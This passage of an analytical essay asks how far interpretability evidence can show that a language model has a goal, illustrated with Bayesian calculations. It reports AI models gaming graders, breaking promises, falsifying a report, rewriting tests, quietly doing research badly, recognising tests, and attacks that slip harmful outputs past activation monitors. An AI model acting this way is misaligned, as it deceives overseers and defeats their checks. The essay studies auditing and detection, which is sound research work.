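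Herrmann and Levinstein also thought models did too little for anyone to infer stable beliefs from their behaviour alone. Models now carry out long tasks with software tools, so there is much more behaviour to study. But they have also become better at recognizing tests. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model had to choose between the preferences of users and those of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. It chose the users' preferences, which fitted the pattern of serving users, but its stated reason was that graders would reward this choice.

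Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, instead wants researchers to look inside a system and identify its propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards a proposition (for example, "it is hot outside"). He uses these terms in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind, so a thermostat set to 70 degrees in a room at 60 represents the temperature as 60 and has the goal that it be 70. His ideal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's goals and judgments. During a game of chess, the log might list the goal of winning and 80% confidence that a certain queen move will achieve it.

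Finding out which concepts are active inside a model would not be enough to establish its goals. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Even a complete proposition can be part of a belief or a goal. A model may believe that banks often refuse loans to a certain group, or it may have the goal of refusing them.

Current methods are better suited to identifying beliefs than goals. According to Chalmers, most theories of what an internal state represents rely on information, use or both. A state carries information about cats if it tends to be active when cats are present, and it has the right use if it makes the system talk about cats or seek them out. Information is little help in identifying goals. A thermostat's setting, for example, stays at 70 whatever the temperature in the room, so it carries no information about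 whether the goal has been reached.

Researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers, to read a property off a network's activations. For a network that played the board game Othello, they could label the training examples because they knew which squares held black pieces. They can't label examples by goal unless they already know what the model's goals are. Features from sparse autoencoders raise a similar difficulty. One feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters people, and researchers labelled it "sycophancy". But as Chalmers notes, a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the label does not show that the model aims to flatter.

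Use comes closer to what a claim about a model's goals asserts. On one common principle, a system desires *p* roughly when it acts in ways that would bring about *p* if its beliefs were true. This principle is very similar to Fodor's law and covers just as many unobserved situations.

Chalmers does not require each goal to have its own part of the network. A stricter view, which would suit circuit research, is that "the model has goal *G*" is true only if some internal state represents *G* and guides what the model does. On this view, the chess program had no aim concerning its queen, though Dennett would allow that it did. But a state that affected only one action on one prompt would hardly count as a goal, so even on the stricter view, the claim depends on what would happen in situations nobody has tested.

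### Standards for an internal goal

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. They were writing about beliefs, and goals would need some changes:

| Standard | What it requires of a belief | What a goal would need |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know | Goals are not true or false, so success replaces accuracy: the model tends to bring about *G* when it is able to and has the facts right |
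| Coherence | It survives rephrasing, and adding "not" reverses it | The model pursues *G* however someone describes the situation, and does not also pursue its opposite |
| Uniformity | The same internal code works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers | The same state guides action in different kinds of task, such as coding and conversation |
| Use | The model relies on it in producing its output | Changing the state redirects the model towards a different outcome while its beliefs stay the same |

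No single standard is enough. Other researchers had trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones with high accuracy, using only statements without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", probe accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. They explain that many properties, such as being true and easy to check online, coincide with truth in any practical set of examples. The same problem arises with goals, because helping the user and pleasing the grader call for the same action in most of a model's training. A probe meant to detect one could easily be detecting the other.

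Some evidence counts against uniformity even for beliefs. In one study, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were phrased negatively. Herrmann and Levinstein consider uniformity partly a practical requirement, since a model could track truth piecemeal, in a way people would find hard to read. Uniformity matters more for goals. If a state guides action only in coding tasks, the model has that goal when it codes, but calling it the model's goal without qualification would be misleading.

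The last row of the table also needs a new kind of experiment. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a prompt describes someone who has to go out in the rain and doesn't want to get wet. They can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher alters the internal state for "umbrellas keep people dry" so that it registers as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the state works as a belief. To test for a goal, the researcher would leave that belief alone and change what the model is trying to achieve. A model trying to get the person wet should use the same belief to advise against the umbrella.

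### Two steps from a circuit to a goal

Researchers who have found a circuit usually know that part of the network affects certain outputs on certain inputs. To conclude that the model has goal *G*, they must also show that this part represents *G* as something to bring about, and that their findings on the tested inputs hold in all the situations that matter.

The difficulty with the first step is that many things besides goals affect outputs. Suppose a coding agent sometimes rewrites the tests that are meant to check its work, and deleting one direction in its activations lowers the rate from 30% to 2%. The direction might carry any of the following:

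- the information that the task includes test files the agent can edit
- the belief that its score depends on passing the tests
- a habit of editing tests, left over from training
- the goal of getting a high score

Deleting the direction could have the same effect in all four cases, so changing the situation would be more informative. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model seeking reward would redirect its efforts if it came to believe the tests no longer determined its reward. So the researcher could tell the agent that its score now depends on a written summary. If the agent then leaves the tests alone and exaggerates in the summary, and deleting the direction stops the exaggeration too, the goal is the best of the four explanations. If it keeps editing the tests, the habit is more likely.

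Højmark and colleagues describe a related experiment that Anthropic carried out on its model Claude Fable 5. The model's activations differed between training tasks that were easier to cheat on and those that were harder. When researchers pushed the activations away from the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is good evidence that the model has such a representation and uses it. But it might use the representation because it seeks the grader's approval, or because the grader's preferences are a good clue to what its developers want. Disrupting the representation could lower the reward in either case.

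The second step can fail even if the first succeeds. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, often generalizes poorly. Anthropic's efforts to shape the character of its model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A researcher studying one of those contexts could correctly identify a state that represents honesty and guides Claude's behaviour there, but still be wrong to conclude that Claude aims to be honest.

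Some training carries over to situations unlike those in the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic found that training on cases close to a test of misbehaviour improved results on that test but not on separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, improved behaviour more widely. So did training on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, although neither the documents nor the stories resembled the tests. Researchers therefore have to find out how far each trait extends, and a high score on one test is weak evidence that a trait extends beyond it.

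Researchers also cannot infer a model's values from the examples used in its alignment training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave models an extra stage of training on documents about their "model spec", a developer's description of how its model should behave. Two models that then had identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed.

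Interpretability can help with the second step by checking whether the same state is active, and has the same effect, in new kinds of situation. Until someone has checked this, it is safer to state which inputs the claim covers. Højmark and colleagues, for example, treat reward-seeking as a property a model has on a specified range of inputs. They suggest that a model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

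### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Stating the scope still leaves a claim about what the model aims at within it. Højmark and colleagues avoid even this in their main result, which compares early and late versions of the same model. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure it, they change the belief and see whether the behaviour follows:

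1. They pick a choice between two styles of computer code that work equally well, such as building a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.
2. They write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer's leadership prefers loops.
3. They write a matching set with the preferences reversed.
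4. They train one copy of the model on each set, then give both copies the same programming tasks.

If *r*₁ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions and *r*₂ is how often the second does, the measure is

Δ = log(*r*₁ / (1 − *r*₁)) − log(*r*₂ / (1 − *r*₂))

Δ is positive if the model's behavior favors the grader and negative if it favors the leadership. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive to small changes when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

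The documents must give the two authorities conflicting preferences because models infer one authority's preferences from another's. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and used comprehensions. A model whose only goal is to help users might likewise copy the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

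Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law. When the documents set any two of those three against each other, the gap between the two changed comparatively little across versions. Better absorption of documents should have widened those gaps too, so this result counts against it as the sole explanation.

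They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and can then complete its work only by using that tool. In both sets of documents, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
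|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

In a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again small early and large late.

The comparative claim is that Δ is larger on these tasks for the late version than for the early one. This doesn't imply that the late version always seeks reward, so the 13% of runs in which it kept its promise don't contradict the claim. The claim is also less vulnerable to flaws in the method. For example, if the documents made the grader sound more authoritative than the leadership, Δ could be positive even in a model that doesn't seek reward. But that wouldn't explain why Δ grew, because both versions read the same documents.

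A check on the method shows the same advantage. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or leadership, and tested whether Δ revealed which was which. It mostly did, but on three of four sets of tasks Δ taken alone wrongly indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Comparing this version with the original model correctly showed a shift towards users.

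The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. It also depends on the documents having changed only the intended beliefs, which the researchers did not check broadly on unrelated prompts. Extending the result to other models or to long projects still requires the second step.

The result also leaves part of the first step unsettled, because a model can care about its grader for different reasons. It might want approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval so that its developers won't modify it and it can pursue some other goal later. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, and both could produce the figures in the table. A model with the second motive would lose its reason to please the grader once the grader could no longer affect its future, but none of these tasks creates that situation.

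## How strongly do partial findings support claims about goals?

The promises that o3 broke can't show why it might care about its grader, because wanting approval for its own sake and wanting it for the sake of some later goal predict them about equally well. A finding supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this. If *H* is the claim and *E* is the finding,

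likelihood ratio = P(*E* given *H*) / P(*E* given not-*H*)

odds of *H* afterwards = odds of *H* beforehand × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

The same method can provide very strong evidence that a mechanism exists when it finds one, but only very weak evidence that none exists when it fails to find one.

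### Finding a mechanism

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a goal it hides from its developers, and researchers search for and find a feature that is active when the model misleads someone. If their method finds such a feature in 80% of models with a hidden goal and 40% of models without one, the finding is twice as likely when there is a hidden goal, and the chance rises to 18%. The 40% is plausible because a harmless model may need to represent deception to summarize a detective novel. If the method found such a feature in only 1% of harmless models, the finding would be 80 times as likely when there is a hidden goal, and the chance would rise to about 90%. Someone who has tried the method only on the suspect model doesn't know how often it finds such a feature in harmless models, so they can't tell which estimate is right.

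A convincing result can be weak evidence, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT shows. Their annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for single neurons, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a more meaningful unit than an arbitrary direction.

Rival explanations matter as much as false alarms. In the example of the coding agent that rewrites its tests, the goal of getting a high score was one of four explanations for the effect of deleting a direction. If all four are equally likely beforehand and predict the effect equally well, the goal explanation still has a 25% chance of being correct after the experiment.

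Suppose the follow-up experiment, in which the agent learns that its score depends on a written summary, turns out as the goal hypothesis predicts. If this result has a probability of 60% under that hypothesis and 10% under each rival, the likelihood ratio is 6, and the probability that the agent has the goal rises from 25% to 67%. Repeating the first experiment a thousand times would not have produced this increase.

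How researchers choose their tasks also affects the ratio. Suppose a state guides a model either in all of 20 kinds of task or in only 5 of them. If researchers study one kind because they have already seen the state guide the model there, they will find it in either case, and the ratio is 1. If they instead draw two kinds at random and find the state in both, the probability of that result is 1 if the state guides all 20 kinds and 5/20 × 4/19 = 1/19 if it guides only 5, so the ratio is 19. Shallow studies of two random kinds of task can therefore give stronger evidence about a model's general goals than a thorough study of one task where the model misbehaved.

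### Finding nothing

Suppose instead that researchers search for a harmful mechanism and find none. Before the search, the chance that the model has one is again 10%. The search covers 30% of the model's computation, detects 80% of the harmful mechanisms in that part and never raises a false alarm. Assume for now that a harmful mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation.

Of 1,000 such models, 100 have a harmful mechanism. In 30 of these, the mechanism is in the part that the researchers search, and they detect it in 24. They find nothing in the other 76 or in the 900 harmless models. Of the 976 models with a clean result, 76 have a harmful mechanism, so a clean result lowers the chance of one from 10% to about 7.8%. The likelihood ratio is 0.76, which is close to 1 because the search would probably find nothing even if the model had a harmful mechanism.

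If *p* is the chance beforehand, *c* the coverage and *d* the detection rate,

chance after a clean result = *p*(1 − *cd*) / (1 − *pcd*)

| Coverage | Detection rate | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 7.8% |
| 30% | 100% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 80% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 80% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 99% | 0.1% |

At 30% coverage, even a perfect detector hardly helps, because it can't detect anything outside the part it examines. Lowering the probability from 10% to 1% requires *cd* to be about 91%, and lowering it to 0.1% requires about 99%. A speaker in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* reached a similar standard without this calculation, and thought that ruling out a deceptive feature by listing all of a model's features would require something like 99.9%. Starting from 10%, that would leave a probability of about 1 in 9,000.

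If the same imperfect search had found a harmful mechanism, that would have proved the mechanism was there, because the search raises no false alarms. Real methods do raise false alarms, which weakens both positive and clean results as evidence. If this search also raised an alarm on 24% of harmless models, a clean result would be equally probable with and without a harmful mechanism, so it would provide no evidence about whether one was present.

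It is also unclear what "30% of the computation" means in a real model. For the copy suppression head, McDougall and colleagues obtained figures between 25% and 82%, depending on the measure. Using 25% as the coverage in this calculation would put the chance after a clean result at 8.2%, while using 82% would put it at 3.7%.

### Where would a harmful mechanism be?

Convenience is the only reason to assume that a harmful mechanism is equally likely to lie anywhere. Without this assumption, coverage matters less than *w*, the chance that the mechanism, if there is one, lies in the part that researchers search. In the formula, *w* replaces *c*.

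Researchers who know where to look can make *w* larger than the coverage. If they search 30% of the computation but have good reason to think there is a 70% chance that the mechanism would be there, a clean result lowers the chance that the mechanism exists to 4.7%. But if they search the 30% that is easiest to interpret, *w* might be only 5%, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 9.6%. The second case is a serious worry because the parts that are easiest to explain may be the ones that do things much weaker models can also do.

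Something might also push a mechanism out of the tools' reach. In 2024 Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that made a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to monitors, including probes and sparse autoencoders. The attacks got harmful answers more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of them. In a longer test, the defenders retrained their monitor on all the earlier attacks after every round, and the attackers still found a new way past it more than 70 times. The experiment shows that a model can produce the same behaviour with very different activations, some of which a given monitor will miss. It doesn't show that ordinary training pushes mechanisms out of reach, because these attackers were trying to fool the monitors.

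A mechanism may also have several pieces. Suppose it has five, each equally likely to be anywhere in the network, independently of the others. If any one piece is enough to recognize the mechanism, a search of 30% of the network has five chances to detect it, and finding nothing lowers the chance that the mechanism exists from 10% to 2.7%. If researchers would recognize the mechanism only after seeing all five pieces, the search covers them all in about one case in 400, and finding nothing leaves the chance at almost 10%. The indirect-object circuit is closer to the second case, because nobody who saw only one head copying a name or signaling a repetition would guess the whole procedure.

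### An audit with a known answer

Nobody can measure how often a method detects hidden goals in ordinary models, because nobody knows which of them have hidden goals. Researchers can estimate this by planting a goal themselves. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues did so with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on documents about invented biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One invented bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the biases, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. It had apparently learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

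Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data.

This audit is good evidence that auditors can uncover a hidden objective and that interpretability can help. It is weaker evidence about how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams had two advantages over the fourth team. One of these, access to the training data, was a large advantage because the data contained documents describing the biases the model was exploiting. A developer whose model had picked up a goal by accident might have no such documents to find. The audit also covered only one model, so it provides no false-alarm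 rate.

Anthropic discusses this audit in its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Of the company's major exercises of this type, it was the only one in which researchers had gone to great lengths to make the planted trait hard to discover. The report describes three others:

- An automated auditing agent identified the odd behaviour in 7 out of 10 models that had instructions to behave oddly. One of the models it missed was quietly doing research badly, which is easy to confuse with a lack of ability.
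- The automated audit rated four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as less well aligned than the models they were compared with. A brief manual review found highly concerning behaviour in all four, but also some concerning behaviour in the comparison models.
- A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs in a set of five models and did not flag the two harmless ones.

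These exercises relied mainly on the models' behaviour, so they provide little evidence about the detection rate of interpretability. The last exercise provides a false-alarm rate, but from only two harmless models. A method that raised false alarms on half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. Anthropic also points out that all the models in these exercises were weaker than its best ones, which are the most likely to evade detection.

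### What developers and reviewers have concluded

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and how Anthropic tested it, includes findings from several person-weeks of open-ended investigation by interpretability researchers using manual and semi-automated methods. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that such an investigation would have caught a coherent misaligned goal that was active in a wide range of contexts. It did not think the investigation was likely to catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts the researchers studied.

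Suppose that the 10% chance of a harmful goal consists of 5% for a broad goal and 5% for a narrow one, and that an investigation detects 80% of broad goals but only 10% of narrow ones. If the investigation finds nothing, the chance of a broad goal falls to about 1%, but the chance of a narrow one only falls to 4.7%. Anthropic similarly ruled out dangerous coherent goals with high but not perfect confidence, but assumed that rare, context-dependent misalignment might remain.

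Anthropic based the first conclusion only partly on interpretability. It wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment by studying a model in isolation, so it also considered how it had trained the model, how earlier models had behaved and what this model could do. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden side task while a monitor watched its reasoning, and it succeeded only 18% of the time.

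Interpretability also played a supporting role, which may have been its more useful one. In Anthropic's view, the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments is that a model may detect a test and behave differently in it. Its researchers therefore tried to suppress features that might lead the model to identify a situation as a test. They did this with steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's activations, and ran most of the important evaluations both with and without steering.

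Even a limited understanding of how a model recognizes tests can make behavioural tests much more informative. Suppose that the tests expose 90% of harmful models that don't recognize the test and 20% of those that do. If half of the harmful models recognize it, the tests expose 55% overall, and a clean result lowers the chance that a model is harmful from 10% to 4.8%. If steering reduces the share that recognize the test from half to a tenth, the tests expose 83%, and a clean result lowers the chance from 10% to 1.9%. Researchers can do this without knowing anything about the model's goals, but they need evidence that the steering suppresses test recognition without disturbing the behaviour they want to observe.

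METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 in March. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which a model's awareness of being tested may have reduced. In terms of the calculation, METR thought the detection rate might be lower than Anthropic supposed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers newer models, including Claude Mythos 5. One of its main claims is that these models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment, an examination of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Interpretability bears most directly on the alignment assessment. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts,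 Anthropic claims instead that the expected harm is low.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did no interpretability research of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' abilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. But they considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

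This reasoning relied little on evidence about the models' goals, whether from interpretability or elsewhere, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan poses little risk of catastrophe whatever its goals are. As models become more capable, this reassurance will weaken, and judgments of risk will have to rely more on evidence about goals.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can verify such arguments yet. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. Anthropic's August report partly addresses the second problem by dividing its argument into numbered claims.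 But its four grounds for the claim about pervasive misalignment are not independent. For example, if a new kind of training produced goals that earlier models never had, both the record of those models and the audit methods developed on them would become less informative.

### Is partial understanding worth relying on?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and worked on several studies of misleading explanations, thinks partial findings can support claims about a model's goals when combined with other evidence. He argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception in highly capable models, and that no other known method will either. He therefore recommends using several imperfect safeguards with different weaknesses, so that one may catch what another misses.

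Combining behavioural tests with a partial search of a model's computation works better if the two have different weaknesses. Suppose the tests expose 70% of harmful models, so that passing them lowers the chance that a model is harmful from 10% to 3.2%. If the tests and the search fail independently, searching 30% of the computation and finding nothing harmful lowers the chance further, to 2.5%. If the search would detect only mechanisms that the tests expose anyway, the chance stays at 3.2%. Adding more interpretability methods that examine the same 30% doesn't help much. Without the behavioural tests, they could never bring the original 10% chance below 7.2%.

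Nanda and colleagues have also proposed judging interpretability by its results on proxy tasks, chosen so that success would mean progress towards the ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues object in *Position* that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite cases where probes built on sparse autoencoders stopped working well when the data changed. The objection is sound, but it also applies to behavioural tests, and it is a reason to choose varied proxies, which Nanda could accept.

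Other researchers aim for complete mechanistic understanding, which Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability. The best argument for it is that showing that a model lacks something, such as a goal, requires explaining nearly all of the model. One side in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* estimated that an explanation accounting for less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would, in effect, describe a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

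The field was a long way from explaining 98%. Induction heads, which help a model continue sequences it has seen before, are among the best-known mechanisms in language models. Yet the speakers estimated that replacing them with a program that does only strict induction would recover just 10% to 20% of what the heads contribute. The more optimistic side didn't think 99% was necessary, but admitted that it would lose much of its hope if it were, because models are probably full of dull rules of thumb that interact in strange ways. In its view, most of what makes GPT-4 more worrying than GPT-3.5 comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails, and researchers could study those directly.

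That reply is an argument about *w*. Researchers who know which abilities a harmful plan would need can concentrate on the parts of the model that provide them, and a clean result is then stronger evidence than the overall coverage suggests. They still have to show that they have identified the right parts. The 99% requirement applies only to claims of absence. Someone who finds a harmful mechanism and confirms it by intervention doesn't need to explain the rest of the model first.

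The sceptical side of the dialogue considered mechanistic interpretability far from useful and saw no plausible account of how it would let people audit a model for deception. It wanted researchers to pick a practical task and compare interpretability with other methods. "Far from useful" is now too harsh, because the hidden-objective audit has since taken place and Anthropic has begun to report interpretability work in its risk assessments. The request for comparisons is still reasonable. A fairer version of the audit would give every team the same training data and let only some of them look inside the model.

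Partial understanding can also do harm. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Suppose a company searches 30% of a model, correctly finds nothing harmful there, and is so reassured that it skips the behavioural tests. The remaining chance of a harmful mechanism is then 7.8%, whereas the tests alone would have brought it down to 3.2%.

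### How to cite a finding

Readers can judge what a finding supports only if whoever cites it passes on enough detail. They need to know:

- which inputs the researchers used, and how they chose them
- what they changed inside the network, and what they replaced it with
- on which of those inputs the claim failed
- how much of the network and how many kinds of task they examined
- which other explanations would predict the same results

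Many overstatements follow a few patterns, and Joshi and colleagues collect several of them in *Position*. In one pattern, researchers show that a component is enough to change a behaviour, and readers conclude that the behaviour can't occur without it. In another, researchers steer a model towards refusal by adding a direction to its activations, and someone reports that the model represents refusal along that direction. However, the direction may combine several concepts or work through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

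When researchers find nothing, a citation of the result should include what their search would have found. "Interpretability researchers found no hidden goals" could describe a search that detects nearly all hidden goals or almost none. It helps to add how often the same search has detected planted goals and how often it has raised false alarms on harmless models. Readers can then combine these rates with their own prior estimate of the chance that the model has hidden goals, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for their purpose.

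The invented study of the coding agent could easily lead to this sentence:

"Researchers have found the circuit that makes the agent cheat, proving that it wants a high score."

With some further invented details, a more accurate version would be:

In 400 runs on coding tasks with editable test files, deleting one direction in the agent's activations reduced how often the agent rewrote the tests from 30% to 2%. The 8 remaining cases are unexplained. When the researchers told the agent that its score depended on a written summary, it exaggerated in the summary instead, and deleting the direction largely stopped this. They did not try other kinds of task or look for other parts of the network with the same effect. The agent may want a high score, or it may take the score as a sign of what its developers want.

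This version is much longer and may not fit in an abstract. If it doesn't, the first thing to cut is the claim about what the agent wants. "On coding tasks with editable tests, deleting one direction nearly stopped the agent from rewriting them" is about as short as the original sentence, and the experiment fully supports it.
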